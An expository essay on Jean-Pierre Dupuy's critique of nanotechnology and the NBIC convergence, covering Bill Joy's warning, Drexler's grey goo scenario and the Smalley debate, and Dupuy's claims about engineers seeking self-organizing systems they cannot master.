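# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's critique of nanotechnology and the NBIC convergence

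## Dupuy, nanotechnology and the plan to merge four technologies

Jean-Pierre Dupuy is a French engineer and philosopher who, in the years after 2002, criticised nanotechnology and an American plan, known as NBIC (nano, bio, info, cogno), to merge it with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He argues that when engineers set out to build systems that organise themselves, part of their aim is to create systems they will not master. Critics of a new technology usually warn instead that its makers may lose control of it.

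Born in 1941, Dupuy trained at the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines, which have long supplied the French state with senior engineers. In 1982 he founded CREA, a research centre at Polytechnique, with the writer Jean-Marie Domenach. Its researchers worked on models of self-organization in the human sciences and on the philosophy of cognitive science, and both subjects recur in his later writing on nanotechnology. He taught philosophy and the ethics of technology at Polytechnique until 2006 and was also a professor at Stanford. Unusually for a philosopher, he sat on the Conseil général des mines, a council of senior state engineers that advised the French government on industry.

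### What nanotechnology was around 2000

Nanotechnology involves designing and making structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a strand of DNA is about two nanometres across. Enthusiasts like to trace the field to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech in 1959. Feynman said that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". He argued that a physicist could in principle make a substance a chemist had written down by putting each atom where the chemist wanted it.

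In *Living with Uncertainty* (2005), Dupuy and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum quote the talk but consider it a poor account of nanotechnology's origins. They point out that chemists had been manipulating matter on the atomic scale for at least two centuries, and that if nanotechnology were only that, it would need no new philosophy. They look for its novelty in the assumptions about nature and life that researchers bring to the work.

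What had certainly changed since Feynman was the instruments. In 1981 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, built the first scanning tunnelling microscope. Its working part is a needle that tapers almost to a single atom. The operator brings the needle so close to a surface that electrons leak across the gap, and because the current drops steeply as the gap widens, it gives the height of the surface atom by atom. The same needle can push atoms about. Dupuy and Roure (2004), in *Les nanotechnologies*, an official report for the Conseil général des mines, give tools of this kind the leading part in the story. They reject the axiom that science always comes first and technique follows: here new instruments opened up new fields of basic research. (Françoise Roure, the co-author, was an inspector general in the French civil service.)

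President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, or NNI, in January 2000 to coordinate research across the American federal agencies. According to Dupuy and Roure, governments around the world were spending €3.5 billion a year on nanotechnology by 2003, and the sum was growing by 40 per cent annually. The United States spent €1,070 million, of which €770 million was federal money. Japan spent €810 million. European states spent €800 million (including €250 million by Germany, €180 million by France and €130 million by Britain), and the European Union added €350 million. All other countries, including China, India and South Korea, spent €511 million. Dupuy and Roure admit that these figures are imprecise. Some countries count researchers' salaries and others do not, and no national industry or trade tables listed nanotechnology separately.

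Little of this had reached the shops. In February 2004, Roure (2004) gave tennis rackets as an example of commercial success. A French company had taken more than 5 per cent of the American racket market in two years with frames strengthened with carbon nanotubes, minute cylinders of carbon atoms. The US Department of Commerce cited the rackets when it argued for a bigger NNI budget. Roure also reported a forecast by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, of a world market of $1,000 billion a year before 2015. An industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, put the market at $45.5 billion in 2002 and expected $700 billion by 2008. When Dupuy and Roure repeated the NSF's forecast that November, they added that its method was unpublished. They did not mention that its shares for computing, materials and the life sciences (57,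 32 and 17 per cent) add up to 106 per cent.

Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that most of what nanotechnologists had produced was materials, and that the problems with materials are problems of toxicity. They are more interested in the ideas that drive the technology, which they think have effects whether or not the devices are ever built. The modesty of the products therefore doesn't undermine their critique, but a reader who wants to check it has to find out what engineers were trying to do, which a list of products for sale won't show.

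### The American plan and the European reply

In December 2001 the NSF and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on what the four NBIC fields could do together. Mihail Roco, the engineer who had done most to set up the NNI, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the NSF, edited the results and published them in June 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*.

The technical case for merging the fields is simple. Nanotechnologists can make probes and sensors small enough to work inside a cell. In return, biologists can offer the machinery that cells use to recognise and move molecules, which nanotechnologists would otherwise have to invent. Both need computers to model their work. Cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, learn and reason, is included because the goal in the volume's title, improving human performance, requires an account of the mind.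 The volume has a four-line motto, with one line for each field.

Within ten to twenty years, according to the workshop, broadband links between brains and machines would transform factory work, "ensure military superiority" and make new sports and art forms possible. Control over the genetics of people, animals and crops would "greatly benefit human welfare". One contributor imagined a sixth sense that would let a reader absorb a whole book and reason with its contents immediately. Dupuy and Roure thought the volume probably broke every record for hyperbole. They listed its promises as the unification of the sciences, material and spiritual well-being for everyone, world peace and an end to language barriers.

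Dupuy and Roure also write that the 2002 report launched the nano programme, but the NNI was already running. The mistake matters a little because it makes the report's visions look like the original basis for the spending. Their own breakdown of the NNI budget suggests more modest aims. Synthetic nanostructures took 45 per cent of the research money and the architecture of systems 20 per cent, while research on biological systems at the nanoscale got 14 per cent. Dupuy and Roure conclude that the core of the American effort was still the miniaturisation of electronics, and that talk of enhanced human beings served, at least in the media, to supply the element of dream. The 2002 report is therefore good evidence of what some influential people in American science policy hoped for, but weak evidence of what most funded laboratories were doing.

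The European Commission took the volume seriously enough to convene a group of 25 experts, led by the Norwegian historian Kristine Bruland, to develop its own position. Dupuy and Roure were members. The group met four times between February and June 2004, and its rapporteur, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, wrote the report. The group's terms of reference listed realism among the guiding principles and included the remark that critics had repeatedly faulted the American document for its sweeping technical assumptions.

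Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, defines such technologies as ones "that enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". On this definition, somebody has to name a goal before technologies can converge, and "improving human performance" is only one possible goal. A Canadian foresight study had already proposed convergence for the health of people and food systems. A Norwegian researcher suggested convergence for waters in which salmon thrive, drawing on fields including genomics, systems theory and economics. Because the goal is open, people can debate it, and the group wanted them to do so before the research began.

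Nordmann contrasts engineering *of* the mind, which means hard-wired changes such as implants, with engineering *for* the mind, which means better tools for finding and handling information. He recommends the second, which was the group's own preference for the mind and the body. The report includes a short piece of science fiction that supports this choice on commercial grounds. In it, brain implants that hold whole databases finally go on sale, but one in twenty never works for its owner, others stop working within months, and a few users go mad. Meanwhile, another firm has been selling a voice-controlled wristband that provides all the same services, and the implants fail as a product.

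Concern for economic competitiveness does not clearly separate the European approach from the American one. Dupuy and Roure report that the group saw the NSF's approach as putting competitiveness first, "rightly or wrongly", but Nordmann also recommends the European programme as a way to strengthen competitiveness. The clearer differences are that the group asked for a strict line between European research and military ambitions, and that it gave the social sciences and humanities a part in setting the goals. *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, by Coenen, Rader and Fleischer, describes the Brussels conference of September 2004 that opened the public debate on the text. The group had stated that its views were not necessarily the Commission's, but according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later EU project on convergence, people came to regard the group's concept as the official European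 approach.

Dupuy's paper for the group was titled "Complexity and Uncertainty", and one passage of the final report is very close to his theme. Nordmann writes there that researchers can get something genuinely new out of self-organization only if they relax their control and the new properties are unknown beforehand, and that unknown properties may carry unknown dangers. If researchers do set out to produce the unpredictable, he argues, others must monitor and constrain their work accordingly. He leaves open whether they do, and asks philosophers of science to find out how far engineers draw on theories of self-organization and whether such theories are any use for making new things.

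### Self-organization and its neighbours

Self-organization is the appearance of order in a system from the interactions of its parts, without a plan imposed from outside or a description of the whole in any single part. A traffic jam can form this way without an accident. One driver brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon cars are stopping altogether, in a jam that moves backwards along the motorway.

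Self-assembly is easy to confuse with this. In self-assembly, components join up spontaneously, but into a structure that their shapes and chemical properties fix in advance. In washing-up liquid, for example, each soap molecule has one end that clings to fat and another that clings to water, so in a greasy pan the molecules always form tiny balls around specks of fat. A chemist who knows the molecule can predict roughly what will form.

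Dupuy does not always distinguish self-organization from self-assembly. To show engineers exploiting the self-organization of living materials, he and Grinbaum cite an experiment of November 2003 in which scientists in Israel built transistors out of carbon nanotubes, using DNA as the scaffold. But one of the scientists explained that the DNA was there to determine where the nanotubes would sit, which is self-assembly. The team wanted exactly the arrangement it had planned, and a nanotube in an unexpected place would have been a fault. Dupuy's argument depends on engineers who aim partly to be surprised, so this example does not support it.

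Bottom-up design means setting up parts and rules and letting the whole system form from them, instead of specifying the whole in advance, much as a host might ask each guest to bring a dish instead of giving a caterer a menu. In nanotechnology, the term also loosely covers any method that builds upward from molecules, including self-assembly. Chip makers use the opposite, top-down method to carve ever finer patterns into silicon, and in 2004 that was the method that made money. Roure estimated that applications of this kind of miniaturisation were months away, and those of the bottom-up approach in computing decades away. Dupuy and Roure nevertheless hold that miniaturisation alone will not be enough, and they connect bottom-up methods directly with the theory of complex, self-organizing systems.

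Cybernetics is the oldest of these ideas. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the 1940s, proposing a science of control and communication in both animals and machines. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of the room with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and compares again. Cyberneticians proposed to describe a hand reaching for a glass in the same way, as a loop in which the body uses each error to correct the next movement. Dupuy had published a history of cybernetics, *Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, in 1994. When he turned to nanotechnology, he looked for its origins among the same people, above all the mathematician John von Neumann.

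Dupuy's main texts on the subject are the following.

- 2004: "Complexity and Uncertainty", his paper for the European expert group.
- November 2004: *Les nanotechnologies*, the official report by Dupuy and Roure.
- 2005: *Living with Uncertainty*, by Dupuy and Grinbaum, on how to judge a technology whose consequences nobody can foresee.
- 2007: "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics", in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*.
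- 2008: "Cybernetics Is an Antihumanism", an essay on advanced technology as a rebellion against the human condition.
- 2010: "The Narratology of Lay Ethics", in the journal *NanoEthics*, on the stories through which members of the public make sense of nanotechnology.
- 2018: a new version of "Cybernetics Is an Antihumanism", in the collection *French Philosophy of Technology*.

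## Bill Joy's warning and what Dupuy made of it

Nanotechnology already had a famous critic before Dupuy published any of these texts. Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a co-author of the Java programming language. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted digital technology for most of the 1990s. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make human beings an endangered species. The article was still drawing attention six months later, when Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, presented it to readers of a Princeton newspaper as a challenge to technologists to think about the morality of their own work.

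### Knowledge in place of uranium

Joy's argument starts with the atomic bomb. To build one, a government needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to process, as well as huge plants and closely guarded information. These requirements have kept the number of nuclear powers small. Joy saw no such limits on genetics, nanotechnology or robotics. To do harm with them, people would mainly need knowledge and computers, which he expected to be a million times more powerful by 2030. He took an example from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease he designed.

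Joy then adds self-replication to his argument. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus or a self-copying machine keeps multiplying on its own after its release. One person, through a mistake or malice, could therefore do the kind of damage that had previously taken a state and an arsenal.

Joy also thought that no one was in a position to stop the work. Competing companies were developing the new technologies, whereas governments had run the nuclear programmes, and nearly every step seemed likely to lead to a medicine or a cheaper product. A career spent trying to write reliable software had also taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He found the Manhattan Project discouraging too. Many of its physicists had joined to get the bomb before Hitler did, yet the work went on after Germany surrendered. He concluded that "a process can take on a life of its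 own".

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up research into knowledge they judge too dangerous to have, though not science in general. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He admitted that inspectors would struggle to check companies that depend on trade secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to swear an oath like the Hippocratic oath and refuse harmful work.

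Much of Joy's warning depends on the premise that knowledge alone is enough to cause mass harm. If making a plague also takes years of laboratory practice, far fewer people can make one than can read about it. Most critics, though, objected to his remedy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling their treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. In 2010 the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a ban on research leading to human-level artificial intelligence would not work, because the research is easy to hide and has peaceful uses. He also expected little from an oath, because governments can pressure scientists, money can tempt them, and they may not know which research will end in harm.

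### Grey goo

Joy took his picture of runaway nanotechnology from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed an "assembler", a molecular machine that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in a programmed order. He argued that living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which makes proteins by linking amino acids one after another. An assembler that could copy itself from materials around it would be a "replicator".

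Drexler imagined a replicator made of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second, so it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. If every copy does the same, the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which turn one replicator into about 69 billion.

If their atoms were all carbon, 69 billion replicators would weigh about 1.4 milligrams, as much as a coarse grain of sand, and would still be hard to see. After 66 doublings, a little over 18 hours from the start, they would weigh more than a tonne, and after 138 doublings, or about 38 hours, more than the Earth. Drexler described much the same sequence and added that the replicators would have run out of chemicals long before then.

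Those numbers hold only as long as every replicator gets its atoms and energy on time. Bacteria can double about every twenty minutes in good conditions, but they run out of food or something eats them before they outweigh the planet. To endanger the world, replicators would have to live on something plentiful, most obviously living matter. Drexler feared tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything and spread faster than anyone could stop them. He called this "gray goo", though he noted that it need be neither gray nor gooey.

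The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a cage-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, said that such machines were impossible. He pointed out in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that one assembler working alone would take millions of years to produce a useful amount of anything. An assembler would therefore have to copy itself to be useful, and this ability was also what made it frightening. He then gave two chemical reasons why an assembler could not work. First, each atom in a reaction responds to all its neighbours, so the machine would have to control many atoms at once, and the space is too small for all the fingers it would need. Second, the fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would often stick to whatever they were carrying and fail to release it in the right place.

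Drexler and several colleagues replied that year. They said that many reactions involve only two reactants, and that a chemist can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tip. Some atoms would stick to the tip, but not all. Ribosomes have neither problem, they argued, so neither can be a law of nature. Drexler and his colleagues also complained that Smalley had assumed a rate of a billion atoms a second, a thousand times Drexler's figure. At Smalley's rate, they said, the machines would overheat and fall apart in milliseconds.

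In their last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that living things can't make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. Drexler answered that he had described a mechanical chemistry that needed no water, and that what remained was an engineering problem. No experiment settled the matter. Researchers have since used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope to trigger chosen reactions at chosen spots. This counts against any blanket claim that positioned chemistry is impossible, but it is still very far from a machine that copies itself.

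Smalley's objections don't affect the rest of Joy's case. Joy's fears about genetics don't depend on Drexler's ideas, because cells and viruses already replicate, and a biologist who wants a replicator can start from one of them.

Drexler himself partly retreated in 2004, no longer warning of an accident but still of misuse. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix proposed factories of molecular machinery that stays bolted in place. Such a factory could make more factories, but no part of it could move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. They argued that nobody needed free-living replicators and that governments should ban them. Somebody could still build one deliberately, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to. They worried more about weapons made by molecular manufacturing.

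### The people Joy left out

Brown and Duguid (2000) answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, on different grounds from Smalley's. John Seely Brown ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid was a social researcher at Berkeley and a consultant to the centre. Drexler and Ralph Merkle had worked with them there on software for designing molecular machines. Brown and Duguid believed that the simulations had proved the machines possible in theory, but they objected that Joy's article left out society.

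Brown and Duguid recall that in the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither group foresaw that protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would greatly slow the industry. Something similar had just happened to genetically modified crops. A year earlier that industry had seemed unstoppable, but now Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, Cargill faced protests over its patents, and shoppers were boycotting the food. Brown and Duguid think forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They give the example of Joy's leap from a simulated nanomachine to one out of control.

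They also argue that a warning can help prevent what it predicts, because people take notice and act. Their examples are Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society. They call such warnings "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and include Joy's among them.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats technology as a force of nature, but the nuclear example is weaker than it looks. Power stations are large and stand where neighbours can see them, and they need licences. Joy was worried about individuals with knowledge and ordinary equipment, whom neither a regulator nor a boycott can easily reach. Besides, one of the things that slowed nuclear power was Chernobyl, and a society that learns from accidents has to survive the first one. With something that replicates, that may be the whole difficulty. (Brown and Duguid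 were also confident that computers were as far as ever from the language abilities of a five-year-old, which nobody would say now.)

### One footnote

Dupuy (2004) mentions Joy only in a footnote, in a February article for the *Annales des Mines*, a French engineering journal. The footnote is attached to the question of how science and technology became so risky that some leading scientists regard them as the main threat to human survival. Dupuy calls Joy one of the most brilliant American computer scientists and says that his warning attracted a great deal of notice and discussion. He quotes Joy's title and subtitle, describes *Wired* as very trendy, and refers the reader to *Our Final Hour*, a 2003 book by the British Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. He doesn't set out Joy's reasoning or mention relinquishment. When he wrote at length about the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007, he didn't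 mention Joy.

Dupuy mentions Joy but does not argue with him. In the lines after the footnote, he instead attacks unnamed philosophers who think that Descartes' dream of mastering nature has gone wrong and that we must now learn to master our mastery. He says they have understood nothing, because the engineers of the future will be aiming at non-mastery. Readers have to infer any disagreement between Dupuy and Joy from this passage and from what Dupuy writes about replicators.

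Dupuy discusses replicators only briefly. He writes that the danger can frighten only those who believe such machines possible, and that denying the possibility is enough to dismiss the "pseudo-risk" with a shrug. Dupuy and Roure repeat this almost word for word in their official report that November. Their only change to the scenario is that a terrorist could also set off the replicators, whereas the February text mentioned only a programming accident.

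Taken literally, this is a poor argument. What people believe has no bearing on whether a machine is possible, and denying a danger protects nobody from it. But in the February article Dupuy seems at least partly to be describing a trick that other people use. He adds in a footnote that Americans were arguing fiercely about whether Drexler's machines could work, and that the French certainly were not. Then he accuses scientists of double talk. Michel Lannoo, head of physics and mathematics at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had said in 2002 that he bought 25 copies of *Engines of Creation* so that everyone in his laboratory would read it. Two years later, the French nanotechnology lobby was mocking Drexler as not serious. Dupuy says researchers promise funders the grandest prospects, then become modest when critics ask about the dangers. Still, "pseudo-risk" is his own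 word, and the sentence appears in the official report without such a footnote, so a minister could easily have read it as a verdict.

By 2007 Dupuy no longer cared who was right. He wrote that Drexler seemed to have changed his mind completely, which overstates Drexler's 2004 retreat, and that unserious ideas shape what scientists imagine as much as serious ones do. This approach suits a critic of ideas, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the biosphere is in danger.

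### Error, terror and design

Dupuy and Grinbaum come closest to answering Joy when they rewrite the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. They say people will lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. The phrase looks like a retort to the subtitle of Rees's book, which lists terror, error and environmental disaster. It applies equally to Joy, who feared both accidents and misuse.

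They add that engineers could set off processes they don't control, and don't expect to control, without building Drexler's self-assemblers. Self-replicating machinery of that sort may never exist. Their claim is about self-organizing systems, so Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections to assemblers, even if correct, don't refute it.

But Joy's catastrophe depends on replication, and without it, the reason to be afraid is no longer obvious. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate solutions to a problem, can produce a design that astonishes the programmer without putting anyone in danger. To argue that surprise could lead to disaster, Dupuy and Grinbaum would have to show that the surprising system can also spread or act on a large scale. Joy explains how this could happen, at least for viruses.

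Joy considers more than mistakes and malice. He had read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to take over from people and thought that people would get used to it. Moravec was acting on an intention rather than being careless, though he wanted robots to be humanity's successors, which is different from wanting to be surprised.

On Joy's account, even if every nanotechnologist had read his article and believed it, the warning would have failed. Most of them would have liked to stop, but they couldn't have trusted their competitors to stop as well, or one person in a million wouldn't have wanted to. The remedy for that is inspection and agreement. If Dupuy is right, the problem is more basic and inspectors can't do much about it, because some researchers hope to make something that surprises them. A warning that they may not be able to control what they make would describe what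 they are trying to achieve.

Joy better explains why a moratorium would fail, and Dupuy more or less uses the same explanation himself. In the February article, Dupuy says that halting research is a naive idea, because the halt would have to be worldwide and the forces behind the research would easily overwhelm it. He lists scientists excited by the thought of great discoveries, companies after enormous markets, governments terrified of losing an economic and military race, and a general habit of trusting technology to contain the harm it does. None of these forces requires a wish to lose control. A manufacturer of carbon nanotubes, for example, wants every batch to come out the same, but would resist a moratorium as hard as anyone.

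He also reports that the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, proposed a moratorium on nanotechnology at the Johannesburg summit in 2002, without success. The same group, he says, had earlier made Monsanto back down over genetically modified crops. Brown and Duguid could cite the Monsanto campaign in support of their view, and Joy could cite the failed moratorium. One likely reason the outcomes differed is that farmers and shoppers could refuse genetically modified crops, while few nanotechnology products were on sale to boycott.

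Dupuy's explanation fits the 1975 Asilomar meeting better. Biologists met there, in California, to agree on safety rules for splicing genes from one organism into another, after a voluntary pause in some of the experiments. Dupuy mentions the meeting to show how scientists once controlled the regulation of their own work. The biologists also heeded the kind of warning Joy would later give, about dangerous organisms escaping, by accepting containment, but they continued to redesign organisms.

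## The assumption that life and mind are machines

Dupuy is more interested in what engineers already take for granted than in what they might build, which was Joy's concern. He calls these assumptions a metaphysical research programme, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for the untestable assumptions about the world that guide a line of scientific research. Atomism is the usual example. For some two thousand years nobody could test the idea that matter consists of tiny indivisible particles, but people who believed it asked questions that would not have occurred to anyone else, such as what shape the particles were. Dupuy and Roure stress that such assumptions limit the questions researchers ask but also provide the original inspiration.

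Popper argued that no research can do without metaphysics, which the positivists had dismissed as a search for answers to questions that have none. According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, people who deny having a metaphysics only make it invisible, and a hidden metaphysics is very likely to be a bad one. Popper wanted philosophers to uncover these assumptions and criticise them by argument, since no experiment could refute them. No experiment can show whether nature is a machine, for example, but anyone can check Dupuy's claim that nanotechnologists think it is one against what they write and build.

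Dupuy looks for the unity of nanotechnology in this assumption because he can't find it in the size of the objects, which chemists were handling long before the field had a name. Size also groups together things as different as a sunscreen, a computer chip and a virus. Some scientists define the field instead by the new properties that materials show at very small scales. Nordmann (2008), in *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, points out that this doesn't help much either, because nanotechnology then becomes whatever anyone can make of those properties. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that a shared metaphysics unites nanotechnology and the NBIC convergence, and that the new ethical problems come from it. So far, though, they have ruled out only size, and there may be nothing that unites the field except the name under which governments fund it.

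### Two propositions

In their official report, Dupuy and Roure say the programme aims to naturalise mind and life, so that both regain their place in the nature that produced them. They say researchers do this by treating nature, life and mind as mechanisms and artefacts.

Dupuy and Roure admit that naturalising the mind and treating it as an artefact look contradictory. To naturalise the mind is to explain it as part of the natural world, much as a physiologist explains digestion, without appealing to a soul. An artefact is something somebody has made, which in ordinary speech is the opposite of natural. In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, his essay for Metanexus, Dupuy calls it a paradox that the project of naturalising the mind is led by a discipline called artificial intelligence.

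The contradiction disappears if nature is seen as an immense computing machine, because returning the mind to nature then means saying that the mind is a machine too. Dupuy imagines a lady asking a cybernetician whether a machine could ever think. The cybernetician replies that the lady is very proud of her own thinking, yet is "only a machine" herself. Dupuy says that cognitive scientists have always wanted to mechanise the mind and never to humanise the machine.

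Dupuy and Roure write that it is only a short step from this assumption to the project of mastering these machines. Researchers first simulate and reproduce them, in artificial intelligence and then artificial life. Later they alter them as engineers would, in biotechnology and related nanoscale and cognitive technologies.

Dupuy and Roure don't explain why the step is so short. The reason is that an algorithm is a procedure in fixed steps, and it doesn't matter what carries them out. A computer that simulates long division really divides, because long division consists only of its steps, whereas a computer that simulates a storm produces no wind or rain. If thinking is an algorithm, anyone who could write down all its steps would already have the plans for a mind. If thinking is more like a storm, even a perfect description of it might be of little use to someone trying to build a mind.

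This reasoning applies less easily to life. A simulated bacterium doesn't infect anyone, so a person who wants a real one has to work with molecules, as nanotechnology does.

Dupuy and Roure draw another reason for building from the early eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people can have rational knowledge only of what they have made. Scientists already follow this principle to some extent when they run experiments and construct models. Dupuy and Roure expect nanotechnologists to take it to its limit by remaking nature in order to know it, although what they then know will be their own product. Nordmann agrees that researchers in such fields learn about the world by first making a new one. But in *Nanomachine*, Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007) see nothing new in this, since chemists have for centuries learned about nature by making things.

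### The motto

Dupuy finds the metaphysics of the NBIC convergence in the motto of the NSF's 2002 volume. According to the motto, whatever cognitive scientists think of, nanotechnologists can build, biologists can put into effect, and IT people can "monitor and control". Dupuy notes that cognitive scientists do the thinking and everyone else carries it out. He believes that cognitive scientists have always aimed to mechanise the mind, so he concludes that their metaphysics, with all its contradictions, is central to the convergence.

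Dupuy infers a lot from a four-line motto. To "think" something may only mean to have an idea for it, and a carpenter can build a chair that a designer thought of without sharing the designer's philosophy. Dupuy and Roure themselves found that the core of the American effort was the miniaturisation of electronics, which requires no theory of the mind. The motto does show that the editors of an official volume were happy to give cognitive science the leading role, but not that chemists with NSF grants had considered the matter.

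The last line of the motto is a bigger problem for Dupuy. It has IT people monitor and control the result, which hardly looks like an attempt to build systems that nobody masters. In his defence, people monitor only things that might do something unexpected, but the IT people's job in the motto is to prevent surprises.

Dupuy can answer from the history of cybernetics. In the Metanexus essay, he contrasts Norbert Wiener, who stood for control and design, with John von Neumann, who stood for complexity and self-organization. Cyberneticians wanted a machine that was both designed and autonomous, but they never worked out how it could be both. Dupuy thinks nanotechnologists have inherited this contradiction, in which case their promise of control would correspond to Wiener's side of it.

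Tracing the engineers' different aims to Wiener and von Neumann is plausible as history, but it makes Dupuy's case too easy. If engineers who want control are following Wiener and those who want surprises are following von Neumann, no motto could count as evidence against him. It also narrows his claim, because non-mastery becomes one of two ambitions in a divided programme.

### Evolution and the genome as software

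Dupuy's favourite example of the mechanised view of life comes from Damien Broderick, an Australian cultural theorist and popular science writer. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote Broderick's retelling of the history of life, in which "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers" lurched about the earth for billions of years, copying themselves, mutating and manufacturing bodies that competed to survive. Broderick describes the resulting living world as a colossal quantity of compressed information. He then asks whether human-designed nanosystems will skip the "Darwinian wandering" and "leap straight to design success".

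Dupuy and Grinbaum think it seems natural for Broderick to ask whether a human mind couldn't do better than evolution only because he has first turned life into an artefact. The metaphor is also circular, since computer scientists modelled genetic algorithms on evolution and Broderick now describes evolution as if it had always been software. A reader who accepts this will see four billion years of life as slow and wasteful programming. Dupuy later contrasted this attitude with that of the French biologist François Jacob, who called evolution tinkering. Dupuy also enjoyed the irony that American science, after its long struggle to keep creationism out of schools, should return to the idea of design, with human beings as the designer.

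Broderick's words are weak evidence, though, partly because he was a writer who built nothing. Dupuy and Grinbaum call his question rhetorical, but it begins "Is it likely that", and rhetorical questions that begin this way usually imply the answer no. By 2008 Dupuy had dropped the question and described Broderick as talking about "the likelihood" of the leap. Even if Broderick did expect it, an engineer who leaps straight to design success gets what was planned, because surprises come from the wandering that Broderick would skip. His words support the claim that people treat life as a machine, but they are evidence against the idea that engineers want machines they can't master.

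Dupuy also objects to the common idea that the genome is a program for building the organism. In the Metanexus essay, he calls it "profoundly illegitimate", both scientifically and philosophically. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite two discoveries against it, cloning and prions. In cloning, the nucleus of an adult cell, placed in an egg without a nucleus of its own, can give rise to a whole animal. Scottish researchers made Dolly the sheep this way from an udder cell. The udder cell and the sheep had the same DNA, and the difference lay in the material around it. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, multiply without DNA by making normal proteins fold in the same wrong way.

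The prion is the weaker example because it passes on only a shape, and the proteins it converts still come from a gene. Cloning is better evidence, though a defender of the metaphor could reply that every program needs a computer and does different things in different circumstances. A more serious difficulty is that a cell has no computer separate from its program. The genes a cell reads depend on its proteins, and it makes those proteins by reading genes, so nobody can draw a line between the instructions and the machine that runs them.

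Still, the metaphor works. When genetic engineers put the human gene for insulin into bacteria, the bacteria made insulin, much as if someone had installed new software. Dupuy and Roure accept that the mechanical and informational metaphors bring unprecedented power over living things, even if they are false. They fear that these successes will put the metaphors beyond dispute, until nobody can see that they are illusions. But astronomers used a false model, with the earth at the centre of the universe, to predict the positions of the planets for more than a thousand years, and they eventually found their mistake, which should make Dupuy and Roure less pessimistic. The program metaphor may also be a fair description of how a bacterium makes insulin but a poor one of how an egg becomes a sheep.

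A few months after that report, Dupuy and Grinbaum wrote that the science of self-organizing systems was already displacing the idea of the mind or the genome as a program. If so, the metaphor was unlikely to become unquestionable soon. It is also unclear whether the idea of the program or that of the self-organizing system is supposed to guide nanotechnology. Dupuy could call both machines, as von Neumann did, but then he would need to define "machine".

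### What nanotechnologists have in common

Nordmann uses the word "technoscience" for research in which describing the world and intervening in it can't be separated. He argues that nanotechnologists have no theory of their own and feel little need for one. They borrow theories that physicists regard as finished, such as thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and stretch them to fit. One account of the current through a molecule may use quantum chemistry and another the terms of electrical engineering, and the two aren't treated as rivals.

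Nanotechnologists want to build things and don't much mind what ultimately exists, an attitude the historian Peter Galison calls "ontological indifference". According to Nordmann, what they share is instruments, software and a few celebrated objects such as the carbon nanotube. He warns that definitions can make this very mixed field seem unified, and in public debate he prefers to speak of particular nanotechnologies.

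Dupuy can reply that he never claimed the researchers shared a theory. A metaphysical programme underlies theories, and researchers who don't care what an electron is may still have a view of what a cell is. Nordmann gives him some evidence. Neurons, genes and whatever stores a computer's bits all consist of atoms, so they can all look like parts for the same construction kit, and researchers describe cells as factories full of molecular machinery. Nordmann finds this naively reductionist, but he also says that hardly any scientist literally believes that everything molecular can be reshaped without limit.

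He also gives a good reason for not inferring beliefs from vocabulary. Engineers call a surface "selective" if some cells stick to it better than others do, even though only the engineer who chose the surface has selected anything.

Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent and Xavier Guchet, who study the history and philosophy of science in Paris, looked at what nanotechnologists actually build and distinguished three kinds of machine, including the Cartesian and the complex. In a Cartesian machine, named after Descartes, each part has one job, as in a clock, and the designer understands the whole machine before it runs. A complex machine, as von Neumann conceived it, has to be built before anyone can know what it will do.

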